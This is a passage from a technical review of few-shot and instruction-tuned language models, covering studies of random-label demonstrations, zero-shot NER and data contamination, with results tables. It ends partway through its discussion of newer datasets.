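| Difficult NLI problems (ANLI round 1, % correct) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 44.2 |

Giving the base model five demonstrations improved its translation as much as fine-tuning it on dozens of other tasks. Translation was absent from the fine-tuning data, but the base model could evidently translate already, which isn't surprising given that about a tenth of its pretraining data was not in English. It needed a prompt that made it translate, and fine-tuning taught it to respond to an instruction.

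The NLI result is better evidence of transfer from other tasks. Demonstrations didn't help the base model, which stayed close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while fine-tuning added eight points. A supervised model scored 57.4%. FLAN had trained on other tasks that involve comparing a statement with a passage, such as reading comprehension, and may have learned part of the skill there. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven sentence-completion tests of common sense and pronouns. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instructions being redundant when the task is simply to continue the text.

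T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with a sixteenth of the weights, and it beat its own base model on all of them. But the GPT-3 scores came from a single prompt per dataset, and they were fragile. When Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on RTE, an NLI dataset, the prompt its developers had used scored 58.8%, not the published 63.5%. The other nine had a median of 53%, and guessing gives about 50%. T0 was less sensitive to wording on RTE, but not on every test. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings, T0's median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompts.

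Wang and colleagues included two trivial baselines, copying the input and copying the answer of a random demonstration. These are the average ROUGE-L scores on held-out tasks, which for classification tasks track accuracy closely:

| Method | 119 English tasks | 35 tasks in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Copy a demonstration's answer | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5, without instruction tuning | 30.2 | – |
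| T0 | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Tk-Instruct (multilingual version for other languages) | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the test tasks | 74.3 | 94.0 |

GPT-3 scored 51.3 on the non-English tasks, but copying an answer from the prompt scores almost the same, so this result doesn't show that it did well. On English tasks, T0 scored only two points above T5, the model it was built from. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long definitions looked too different from the prompts T0 was trained on. If so, T0 had learned to handle new tasks mainly when their prompts were in a familiar style.

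Tk-Instruct's ten-point lead over InstructGPT has a similar explanation, at least in part. Tk-Instruct had trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly this prompt format. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether InstructGPT had trained on some of the test tasks, which would have raised its score. The comparison also used only 20 items per task for the two OpenAI models.

For Min and colleagues, the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. They tested each model in two ways. The direct method asks which label is most probable given the input. The "channel" method reverses this and asks which label would make the input most probable. The table shows averages of accuracy or macro F1 for the four splits that hold out a whole kind of task. Every method used the same 16 labelled examples per test task:

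| Held-out kind | Base, direct | MetaICL, direct | Base, channel | MetaICL, channel | Fine-tuned base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 40.1 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Classification | 37.4 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| Paraphrase detection | 33.7 | 33.1 | 45.4 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| NLI | 34.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 54.6 | 44.3 |

With the direct method, training on other tasks helped substantially only with NLI, and it slightly lowered the scores for question answering and paraphrase detection. With the channel method it helped in all four cases, by between 1 and 15 points. Min and colleagues conclude that MetaICL matches or sometimes beats fine-tuned models. That is true of the channel version, but a model fine-tuned on 16 examples is a weak opponent. (Fine-tuning on the other tasks first and then on the 16 examples usually worked better still.)

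### What the models learned from other tasks

Training taught these models, in part, how to interpret a prompt. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the same datasets without instructions, or with only the name of the dataset, it did substantially worse on held-out tasks. The variety of tasks mattered much more than the number of examples. Tk-Instruct's score rose by a similar amount each time Wang and colleagues doubled the number of training tasks, but it did not improve with more than 64 examples per task. A model with about 770 million weights trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost the same as a model four times its size trained on 128 tasks.

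Wang and colleagues also trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct on different kinds of prompt. ROUGE-L on held-out tasks was 45.0 with a definition alone, 49.3 with two demonstrations alone and 54.3 with both. A model trained only on definitions scored 36.4 when given two demonstrations and no definition, and one trained only on pairs of demonstrations scored 22.4 when given a definition alone. So learning to follow instructions doesn't automatically teach a model to learn from examples, or vice versa.

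The results for small models conflict. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning lowered scores on held-out tasks for models with 8 billion weights or fewer. They suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. But Sanh and colleagues got clear improvements with a model of 3 billion weights, so capacity can't be the whole explanation. They point to differences in their base model, which had learned to fill in gaps in text before it learned to continue text, and in their prompts, which were more varied.

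None of this shows that the models could learn an unfamiliar rule from demonstrations. Min and colleagues tested this directly by replacing label words such as "positive" and "negative" with random English words. The demonstrations still showed which inputs shared a label, but the label words no longer revealed the task. MetaICL's average on held-out classification datasets fell from 43.4 to 30.1, below the 36.0 expected from guessing. The channel version fell from 50.7 to 36.5. When Min and colleagues retrained MetaICL with new random label words at every step, it scored 43.5 on the random labels. So a model can acquire this ability, but ordinary training on many tasks did not produce it in a model of this size.

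### How separate the held-out kinds really are

Researchers have to decide where one kind of task ends and another begins. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their task clusters are partly subjective. Sanh and colleagues call such categories "fuzzy", and they held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to NLI, which they were also testing.

Whether a held-out task counts as new can depend on how tasks are categorised. Researchers commonly use Gigaword, a collection of news texts and their headlines, as a summarisation dataset, but *Super-NaturalInstructions* includes it among its held-out title-generation tasks. A model trained on summarisation and then tested on Gigaword headlines could therefore be said to face either a new kind of task or a familiar one.

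Training data can also include tasks that closely resemble the held-out ones but are categorised differently. When MetaICL held out natural language inference (NLI), which involves judging whether one sentence implies another, the training data still included Climate-FEVER and TabFact, which involve judging whether evidence supports a claim. These tasks are very similar, which may be why NLI was the only held-out task type on which the direct method did much better than the base model.

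That split also has a more basic problem. Min and colleagues state that training and test tasks never overlap, but their own dataset lists put SICK, an NLI collection, on both sides. WinoGrande is on both sides of another split, in which the model trains on some question-answering datasets and is tested on others. That overlap was probably missed because the lists give WinoGrande two slightly different names. The effect on the NLI result is limited, since SICK is one of eight test datasets. Even a rise from 0 to 100 on it would add only 12.5 points to the average, and the direct method gained 15. Still, these overlaps are a reason to check the list of datasets rather than rely on the description of the split.

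It is harder to keep a task out of pretraining data than out of fine-tuning data. Sanh and colleagues note that many websites simply list trivia questions with answers, which is the data one would collect to train a model for question answering. They hypothesise that such material accounts for much of language models' zero-shot ability. They checked that data for their held-out tasks hadn't leaked into T0's pretraining text, and Wei and colleagues found no evidence that overlap with test examples had substantially affected FLAN's scores. Such checks are good at finding copies of known datasets, but they can't rule out task contamination, where the pretraining text contains other examples of the same task.

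### NER systems for "unseen" entity types

Some NER systems are similarly trained on many entity types and tested on held-out ones. The prompts for three well-known systems from 2023 contain the names or definitions of the types to look for, but no demonstrations.

*UniversalNER* describes LLaMA models fine-tuned to find entities of one requested type at a time. For training data, the researchers had ChatGPT mark entities in tens of thousands of passages from a large public text collection and name the types itself, which produced about 13,000 types. Across 43 NER datasets, the models scored 7 to 9 F1 points higher than ChatGPT on average.

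*GLiNER* describes a much smaller model trained on the same ChatGPT-labelled data. The model labels stretches of the input rather than writing text. It turns each type name and each candidate stretch into a vector, and marks the stretch as an entity of that type if the two vectors match well enough. It can therefore score candidates against any type name a user enters.

GoLLIE learns from existing annotated datasets instead. Its prompts are Python code in which each entity type is a class, with the annotation guidelines as a comment. During training, a program shuffles the types, leaves some out, rewords the guidelines and sometimes replaces the type names with placeholders. The model then has to rely on the guidelines, much as MetaICL had to rely on the demonstrations once its label words were random.

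The GoLLIE paper reports which test labels had appeared in the training data. Reporting this overlap is more important and more difficult when ChatGPT has labelled the training data with 13,000 entity types, because these include all the common types and many rare ones. For example, CrossNER's "algorithm" label is new to a model trained on news, but it may not be new to one trained on ChatGPT's labels.

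Golde and colleagues trained GLiNER on different datasets and found that the newer ones produced much higher F1 scores than the older ones, but also shared more entity types with the tests. The datasets also differ in how many entities they contain, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement is due to overlap. Still, a higher "zero-shot" score on those benchmarks may reflect an easier test.

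Removing only the training types that exactly match a test type would leave "geopolitical entity" in training when the test type is "country". Golde and colleagues' familiarity measure accounts for such overlap by comparing meanings. It also depends heavily on how often a type occurs in training, because the ten closest matches carry 39% of the total weight and the hundred closest carry 69%. Suppose "algorithm" is a test type and all the other labels in training have a similarity of 0.4 to it. Its familiarity is 0.63 if it occurs ten times in training and 0.82 if it occurs a hundred times. A plain count of shared types would treat the two cases as the same.

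### Demonstrations from a different task

All the few-shot tests so far used demonstrations of the test task itself. Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, tested whether a demonstration of another task also helps. Each prompt contained a definition and one worked example of a source task, then a definition of the target task and the test input. For a medical exam question, the example might be a yes-or-no question about a paragraph. A program chose the source example closest in meaning to the test input. The ten source tasks included NER on CoNLL-2003. Four of the five target tasks were sets of multiple-choice questions, and the fifth, Financial PhraseBank, involved classifying financial news as positive, negative or neutral.

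Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the demonstration raised LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy from 18.4% with no demonstration to 38.1%, a relative gain of 107%. The relative gain was 18.6% for LLaMA-2 13B (from 47.5% to 56.4%) and 3.2% for GPT-3.5 (from 69.8% to 72.0%).

The first of these improvements is much less impressive than it sounds, because the smallest model's zero-shot scores were far below chance. It got 4.6% on ARC-Challenge, 4.2% on MedMCQA and 8.0% on SciQ, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Presumably it usually didn't answer with one of the options. Guessing on all five tasks would average about 28%, so roughly half of the 20-point improvement only brought the model up to chance, which any example with a short answer could have done.

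Similarity between the tasks explains some of the rest. The best source for LLaMA-2 7B was RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, which raised the average to 48.3%. ARC-Easy is the easier half of the collection that includes ARC-Challenge. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the five source tasks that shared neither topic nor format with any target. The improvements fell to 80.5%, 11.4% and 0.5%. The smallest model's average was then about 33%, only five percentage points above guessing.

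An example from the wrong source task can sharply lower a model's score. On Financial PhraseBank, LLaMA-2 7B scored 34.1% with no demonstration, 65.0% with an example of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and 0.4% with an NER example. Chatterjee and colleagues observed that models tend to copy the source task's labels, so the model probably answered with entity tags after an NER example. Averaged over the five targets, NER examples also slightly lowered the scores of the two larger models. The choice of example mattered too. With a randomly chosen example from CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice set, LLaMA-2 7B scored 0% on four of the five targets.

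A single demonstration of the target task gave LLaMA-2 7B an average of 45.2%, so RACE examples did slightly better than examples from the target task itself. But identifying RACE as the best source requires scoring every source on labelled target data, which a user with a truly new task wouldn't have. To avoid needing those labels, Chatterjee and colleagues propose having the model label eight target examples using each source task in turn. The examples, with their majority-vote labels, then become the demonstrations. The vote can only be useful if the model already gets most of those examples right.

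## Random labels and private messages: does the model learn from the examples?

MetaICL's scores fell below chance when random English words replaced the label words in its demonstrations. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), from the same team, reports that keeping the real label words but assigning them to examples at random barely lowered few-shot scores. If a model does almost as well with random labels as with correct ones, it can't be learning much from which label goes with which input. Later experiments with larger models and longer prompts gave a different result, and in one of them models learned a rule they could not have known from training.

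### Demonstrations with random labels

Here is the start of such a prompt:

```
Review: A warm and funny film.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The cast is superb.
Sentiment: positive
```

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3. They ran each one with both the direct and the channel method, which they count as 12 models. The tests covered 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice ones, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. To save money, they ran the two largest models on only six datasets.

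Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all models by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so the prompt still contains some correct information. Min and colleagues therefore also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. On classification tasks, its performance fell by nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

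To find out what the demonstrations do contribute, the researchers replaced one part at a time:

- **The input texts.** Sentences from an unrelated collection took the place of the real inputs. In most settings this cost 3 to 16 points.
- **The label set.** Random English words took the place of the real labels. With the direct method this cost 5 to 16 points. With the channel method, where the model doesn't have to produce the label, it cost 2 points at most.
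- **The format.** The prompt contained only inputs or only labels. Scores were then about as low as with no demonstrations, or lower.

The most extreme case was MetaICL with the direct method. On classification, unrelated sentences with random labels improved its performance 95% as much as real demonstrations did.

Min and colleagues conclude that whether their models learned a task depends on whether learning must include picking up the link between inputs and labels from the examples. The models didn't do that, but they did adapt to the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. The researchers therefore predict that in-context learning may fail on a task whose input-label link the model hasn't already acquired in pretraining.

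The averages are less conclusive than they look. On many of the classification datasets, several of the models did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. The averages also hide some large losses, such as GPT-J's drop of nearly 14 points on Financial PhraseBank. None of the 26 datasets involved writing text, so the results don't cover summarisation.

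Random labels are still a useful control. A prompt with random labels has the same texts, label words and layout as one with correct labels, so the difference in score measures what the correct pairing of texts and labels adds. The difference from an empty prompt also includes the effect of everything else in the examples.

### Separating recognition from learning

A model that ignores the pairing can still do well if it recognises the task. Given film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", it can work out that the task is sentiment analysis, whatever the labels on the individual reviews. Pan and colleagues define task recognition by this indifference to the pairing:

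```
p_θ(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = p_θ(y | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})
```

The right-hand side of the equation has the inputs and the labels in two separate sets, with no record of which label belonged to which input. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs, so the equation no longer holds.

Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of demonstration to separate the two:

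| Labels | Positive review | Negative review | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | Recognition and learning |
| Random | either word | either word | Recognition only |
| Abstract | 1 | 0 | Learning only |

Prompts with abstract labels also contained no description of the task. The researchers randomly reassigned the numbers to classes for every prompt, because they had found that pretrained models tend to associate even "0" with "negative".

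They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets. Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat with larger models and more demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with eight demonstrations, scored about 10 points above chance. Scores with abstract labels rose steeply with both model size and the number of demonstrations, although small models gained nothing from extra demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones, but the largest LLaMA model did not. Scores with abstract labels rose less steeply on natural language inference than on sentiment analysis, which is easier.

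These results explain some of the earlier ones. Most of Min and colleagues' models had 13 billion weights or fewer, and models of that size rely mostly on recognising the task. MetaICL, with 770 million weights, is probably too small to handle meaningless labels.

However, a model can succeed with abstract labels without learning much. It may judge the review exactly as it always has and learn only that "positive" is now called "1". Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, propose that models first solve the task and then translate the answer into the prompt's label words. They support this with experiments that swap a model's internal states between prompts with different label words, one layer at a time. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of task recognition. The same doubt applies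 to NER when letters replace the entity types.

### Longer prompts, larger models and probabilities

Accuracy measures only whether the correct label had the highest probability, so it doesn't change if that probability drops from 95% to 60%. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore measured probabilities as well as accuracy when they repeated the random-label test. They also used as many demonstrations as fit in each model's context window.

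A language model computes a probability for every token in its input, including the labels of the examples in a prompt. A single run over a prompt with 140 examples therefore shows how well the model predicts the first label, the second label after one example, and so on up to the last. Kossen and colleagues used this to measure how performance changes with the number of examples for Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon models on nine classification datasets.

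The table shows how much log-likelihood two Llama-2 models lost with random labels at the longest prompt length. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over tests. A loss of 0.51 means this probability was typically about 1.7 times as high with correct labels as with random ones.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Accuracy lost, 7B | Accuracy lost, 70B | Log-likelihood lost, 7B | Log-likelihood lost, 70B |
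|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 140 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Subjectivity | 79 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 73 | 30.4 | 27.0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Hate speech | 76 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| AG News (topics) | 45 | 13.4 | 24.4 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Medical question pairs | 47 | 3.8 | 19.6 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 40 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
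| RTE (inference) | 28 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| WNLI (inference) | 57 | 3.0 | 13.6 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The larger model lost between 14 and 35 points of accuracy on eight of the nine datasets, far more than the 0 to 5 points in the 2022 study. In log-likelihood, it lost at least as much as the smaller model on every dataset, but in accuracy the smaller model lost more on three. On the last four datasets, the smaller models did little or no better than guessing even with correct labels, so part of the effect of size is that only the large model had much accuracy above chance to lose.

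Kossen and colleagues think their results differ from those of Min and colleagues because the earlier study used short prompts and mostly small models, included some tasks with near-chance scores and did not measure probabilities. A further test supports the point about probabilities. Randomising a fifth of the labels worsened Llama-2-70B's log-likelihood on SST-2, but its accuracy held roughly steady until about 60% of the labels were random.

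The losses prove that the pairing affects the output, but not that correct pairs had taught the model the task. After 140 reviews with arbitrary labels, another arbitrary label is a sensible continuation, so even a model that can already judge film reviews well may start to imitate the noise. Stronger evidence requires examples that follow a rule the model couldn't have known beforehand.

### Two authors' private messages

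Kossen and colleagues made such a test from their own correspondence. They took the last 151 Slack messages between two of them and removed 42 that were only links, meeting notes and the like. That left 58 messages from one author and 51 from the other, with a median length of 68 characters. Typical messages were "Would 10.30am on Tuesday work?" and "No problem!" The model had to identify who wrote each message, using the authors' first names as labels.

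Always naming the more frequent author would be right 53% of the time. All the Llama-2 models did significantly better than guessing, and their accuracy rose with model size and the number of messages in the prompt. Of the models in the study, only the small instruction-tuned Falcon failed to beat guessing.

The messages were private, so no model can have learned from its training data how these two people write to each other, and the link between message and author had to come from the demonstrations. This result contradicts Min and colleagues' prediction, at least for a simple two-way choice. It is also stronger evidence of learning than results with abstract labels, because "written by this author" isn't a familiar category under a new name.

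The examples and the input-output rule were new, but the kind of task was familiar. People have long tried to identify authors from their writing, and a model trained on web text will have learned which features tend to distinguish writers, such as punctuation, formality and length. The model had to find out which of these features separated two particular people.

The model may also have used clues other than style. Some messages name the person they are addressed to, who is not the author. This can't explain much of the result, since accuracy was very similar when the researchers swapped the two names in the labels. Topic is harder to rule out, because the messages came from one continuous correspondence and appeared in random order. The prompt could therefore include a question about a meeting when the test message was about the same meeting. Using topic in this way would still be learning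 from the demonstrations, but not learning a writing style.

The evidence is also narrow. Kossen and colleagues averaged over 500 random selections, but all came from the same 109 messages, so we can't tell from this how the models would do with other pairs of people.

### When the labels contradict pretraining

A new rule is harder to learn if it conflicts with an old one. Kossen and colleagues swapped "positive" and "negative" in all the demonstrations and counted an answer as correct if it followed the swap. On datasets with more than two classes, they rotated the labels. In AG News, for instance, they labelled stories about world affairs "sports" and sports stories "business".

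After 140 demonstrations on SST-2, Llama-2-70B was only 2 points less accurate with swapped labels than with normal ones, although it was less certain of its answers. On AG News, it was 51 points less accurate after 45 demonstrations. For Falcon-40B, the gaps were 15 points on SST-2 and 58 on AG News. Across most models and datasets, confidence with swapped labels levelled off before it reached the level seen with normal labels, so the researchers doubt that more examples would close the gap. The models learned the arbitrary labels A and B faster than swapped labels, and equally well whichever way they were assigned.

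Explicitly telling the model that "negative" means positive and vice versa improved some scores when there were few demonstrations, but gave no advantage when there were many.

Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. On seven of the nine datasets, the tuned version of Falcon-40B lost more accuracy than the untuned version when labels were swapped. These figures each have a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 points, so single comparisons mean little, but the overall direction is fairly clear. The effect of swapped labels matters for NER because annotation guidelines often contradict ordinary usage, as they do for "Permian".

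The position of an example also affects its influence. When half of the demonstrations followed the normal rule and half the swapped one, the models leaned towards whichever rule came last. A single example can have surprisingly little influence, even when it contains the answer. Kossen and colleagues included the test review itself, with its label, among ten demonstrations. With swapped or arbitrary labels, this raised accuracy, but not to 100%. With four copies of the test review, accuracy reached 100%.

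### Newer tests, and the dispute about mechanism

The largest open model in these experiments had 70 billion weights and a context window of 4,096 tokens, which is small by current standards. The tests with abstract labels and with random labels both suggest that larger models make more use of the pairing of inputs with labels, so today's models probably depend on it more than GPT-J did. GPT-6.1-Terra's success with the artificial fruit-name puzzle also suggests this.

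de Wynter tested the question on a much larger scale, with four models, up to 100 demonstrations and 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks came from formal language theory, where a rule decides which strings of symbols belong to a language. One such rule could be that a string must contain an even number of 1s. The words of a prompt give away little about such a rule, so recognition helps less than it does with film reviews. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of demonstrations, whereas Min and colleagues had seen little improvement beyond eight. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that extra examples mainly help task learning. Still, de Wynter found only limited generalisation to unseen tasks, in a study that also tested the models on strings increasingly unlike the demonstrations.

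Researchers still disagree about whether in-context learning is statistical inference that picks out a concept from pretraining or a learning algorithm that runs inside the network. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, take a position in between, arguing that it goes beyond memorising the training corpus but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) calls the theory unsettled even for the simple mathematical problems on which in-context learning is known to work. It cites models that were trained to fit linear relationships from examples in the prompt but fail when the examples come from a different distribution than in training. A true fitting procedure would handle that change.

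### How much of the improvement is knowing the allowed answers

Most reports of few-shot learning give only an improvement over zero-shot prompting. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, split that improvement into three parts. They gave four instruction-tuned models five random demonstrations from each of nine classification datasets and compared every answer with the one the same model had given without demonstrations:

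- **Label set.** The earlier answer wasn't one of the allowed labels. Asked for the sentiment of a film review, for example, a model answered that the review was complex and thought-provoking.
- **Format.** The earlier answer meant one of the allowed labels, but in words that the scoring program didn't recognise, such as "Entailment Failure" for "non-entailment".
- **Discrimination.** Both answers were valid labels, and the demonstrations changed a wrong one into a right one.

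For each part, the researchers subtracted the cases in which a right answer became wrong or unusable. On average, the label set contributed between 6.3 and 10.8 points of accuracy, depending on the model, and format between 1.6 and 5.5. Discrimination contributed between −1.8 and +0.9. The demonstrations changed many valid answers, but nearly as often for the worse as for the better. For ChatGPT, 13.1% of the valid answers went from wrong to right and 10.4% from right to wrong.

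(The three parts should add up to the whole improvement, but for ChatGPT they come to 14.9 points out of a reported 19.3. Even if all of the missing points belonged to discrimination, it would account for little more than a quarter of the improvement.)

If demonstrations mainly convey the allowed answers, a list of those answers should work almost as well. Long and colleagues added one to the instruction, with these average accuracies:

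| Model | Plain instruction | Labels listed | Five demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 58.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.1 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

For three of the four models, listing the labels improved results as much as the demonstrations did. Compared with the plain instruction alone, ChatGPT would have appeared to gain 18 points by learning the task from five examples, but the demonstrations added nothing once the labels were listed.

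Long and colleagues also repeated the test with a wrong label on every example. ChatGPT's improvement shrank from 19.3 to 18.1 points, and Mistral's from 8.9 to 3.9. These results agree with those of Min and colleagues and don't really conflict with those of Kossen and colleagues, whose large losses came from prompts with dozens of examples.

### The same effect in NER and summarisation

NER offers even more room for this effect, because a model can invent entity types. Long and colleagues' zero-shot prompt for CoNLL-2003 asked the model to find all named entities and classify their types, without saying which types to use. One test sentence was about Japan beating Syria in the Asian Cup. These were the answers:

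| Text | Gold label | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | location | organisation, country | location |
| Syria | location | organisation, country | location |
| Asian Cup | miscellaneous | event | miscellaneous |
| Group C | – | organisation | miscellaneous |
| championship match | – | event | miscellaneous ("championship" only) |
| title | – | event | – |
| Friday | – | date | – |

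Under the strict rule, none of the seven zero-shot answers is correct, so F1 is zero. With demonstrations, three of five answers are correct and no gold entity is missing, so F1 is 0.75. The model appears to have learned NER from five examples.

But the zero-shot answer already contained all three names. If the scorer ignores types, that answer has a precision of 3/7 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.60, so 0.60 of the apparent 0.75-point rise came from using the dataset's type names. Nearly half of the remaining 0.15 came from leaving out "Friday", which a model told that dates weren't wanted would have left out anyway. Only the removal of "title" looks like better recognition of names. A fairer zero-shot prompt would list the four types and define "miscellaneous".

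Across the whole test sets, Long and colleagues had to estimate the three parts from the number of wrong entities per sentence, because a model may mark different stretches of text with and without demonstrations. Their estimates are therefore not in F1 points. Format contributed little, since the instruction already asked for entities and types. The estimates for discrimination ranged from consistently low or negative for ChatGPT to high for GPT-3.5 Instruct, so demonstrations may improve recognition in some models.

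Summarisation has no fixed set of answers, but demonstrations can convey a style. Long and colleagues tested this on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with short summaries. Five demonstrations raised GPT-3.5 Instruct's ROUGE-L from 26.4 to 32.3. When the researchers rewrote the demonstration summaries in more formal language, keeping the meaning, the score fell to 27.6. The corresponding scores for ChatGPT were 25.5, 28.8 and 26.7.

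The formal versions were just as clear about what a summary should contain, but most of the improvement disappeared. The formal examples may have made the models' wording less like that of the references, so the drop doesn't mean that most of the original improvement came from style.

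## Classification tasks published before and after the training data was collected

If a model was already trained on a task, a good few-shot score doesn't show that it learned the task from the prompt. In test-set contamination, the training data contains test items with their answers, which the model may have memorised. In task contamination, the training data contains other worked examples of the same task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates task contamination with school maths problems. A model that has seen three of them may have to reason through a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

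Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, looked for task contamination by comparing datasets published before and after each model's training data was collected. They found no sign of contamination in 51 cases, and only one of these showed a model doing significantly better than always giving the most common answer. The scores don't establish that language models can hardly do new classification tasks, because most of the 51 cases involve models that were poor at classification in general.

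### GPT-3's overlap check

GPT-3's developers could search their own training data. They had tried to remove everything that overlapped with their test sets, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They therefore measured how the remaining overlaps affected the scores. For most tests, a program flagged each item that shared a run of 8 to 13 words with the training data, and the developers then scored GPT-3 on the unflagged items alone. If remembered answers had raised the overall score, this second score should be lower.

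A program flagged test items that might overlap with GPT-3's training data. It flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the tests, but GPT-3 usually scored about the same on the unflagged items as on the full test. On TriviaQA, where GPT-3 had beaten fine-tuned systems, it scored 71.2% overall and 71.3% on the unflagged items. The developers marked two results as possibly contaminated. Without the flagged items, the score fell from 82.3% to 79.3% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and from 88.6% to 86.2% on the Winograd pronoun puzzles. The training data contained 132 of the Winograd puzzles in another format.

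The developers concluded that either their program flagged too much or contamination had little effect. The program certainly flagged too much in reading comprehension, where it marked over 90% of the items in three datasets. In every case they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer. The score on one of these datasets, DROP, fell from 36.5 to 29.5, a larger drop than on PIQA or Winograd, but the developers thought the few unflagged items were probably slightly different from the rest.

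Comparing GPT-3's scores on flagged and unflagged items can't detect task contamination. Training on trivia questions from other sources would raise both scores alike, so they would still match.

Checking for matching words also requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes contamination in closed models as extremely difficult to detect from their behaviour alone.

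### Twelve models and sixteen datasets

Li and Flanigan tested five versions of GPT-3, from the original davinci to GPT-3.5-turbo, and seven open models with about 7 billion weights, including GPT-J, LLaMA and Vicuna. They used 16 classification datasets, making 192 model-dataset pairs. In 136 pairs, the dataset came out before the model's training data was collected, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. They also used Spider, a collection of questions that a model must turn into SQL database queries.

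They looked for contamination in four ways:

| Method | What the researchers did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological analysis | Compared scores on datasets from before and after data collection | Other changes over time can look like contamination |
| Training data inspection | Searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna for worked examples | Misses examples in unexpected wording, and all pretraining data |
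| Task example extraction | Asked each model to write training examples for the task | Misses contamination in models that can't follow the request |
| Membership inference | Checked whether a model's SQL query matched the dataset's exactly | Doesn't work for classification, and misses examples the model can't reproduce |

The second and third methods each missed cases that the other found. Inspection turned up eight sentiment examples in Alpaca's data, for instance, but Alpaca produced none when prompted.

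For the chronological analysis, the researchers counted how often a model beat the majority-class baseline, which gives every item the most common label. Based on the scores in their tables, models beat it at the 99% significance level, with or without demonstrations, in about 75 of the 136 earlier pairs but only 4 of the 56 later ones.

Three of those four successes were on FOMC, a dataset of sentences from the US central bank's rate-setting committee, which the model must label hawkish, dovish or neutral. Li and Flanigan excluded them because the models could write examples of the task on request. Its creators had also tested FOMC on GPT-3 before releasing it, so OpenAI may have trained on their inputs. The extraction test ruled out two more pairs, leaving 51. In the one remaining success, davinci-001 scored 52.9% with demonstrations on a set of political news sentences, against a baseline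 of 39.7%.

### Other explanations for the gap

The newer datasets may simply be harder. Li and Flanigan compared the accuracy of fine-tuned models on each dataset with its year of release and found no relationship (R² = 0.001), so the newer tasks are no harder to learn from a full training set. They could still be harder to do from a prompt, where the model has to infer what the annotators meant by each label. The baseline is also harder to reach by guessing, since four of the seven newer datasets have three labels, compared with one of the nine older ones.

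The weakness of the models matters more. In 44 of the 51 pairs, the model was the original GPT-3, davinci-001 or one of the small open models, and many of these couldn't answer in the right form. Without demonstrations, the original GPT-3 scored 3.3% and 4.5% on two sets of news sentences with three possible labels, far below chance. It had the same trouble classifying film reviews, an old and very common task, scoring 0.3% without demonstrations and 91.7% with them. On CREPE, which asks about false assumptions in questions, four of the open models scored exactly 72.8% with demonstrations, which is the majority baseline, so they probably gave the same answer every time.

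The three strongest models beat the baseline in 33 of their 36 earlier pairs, so for them the contrast with later datasets is striking. But those later datasets number only four. These are their few-shot scores:

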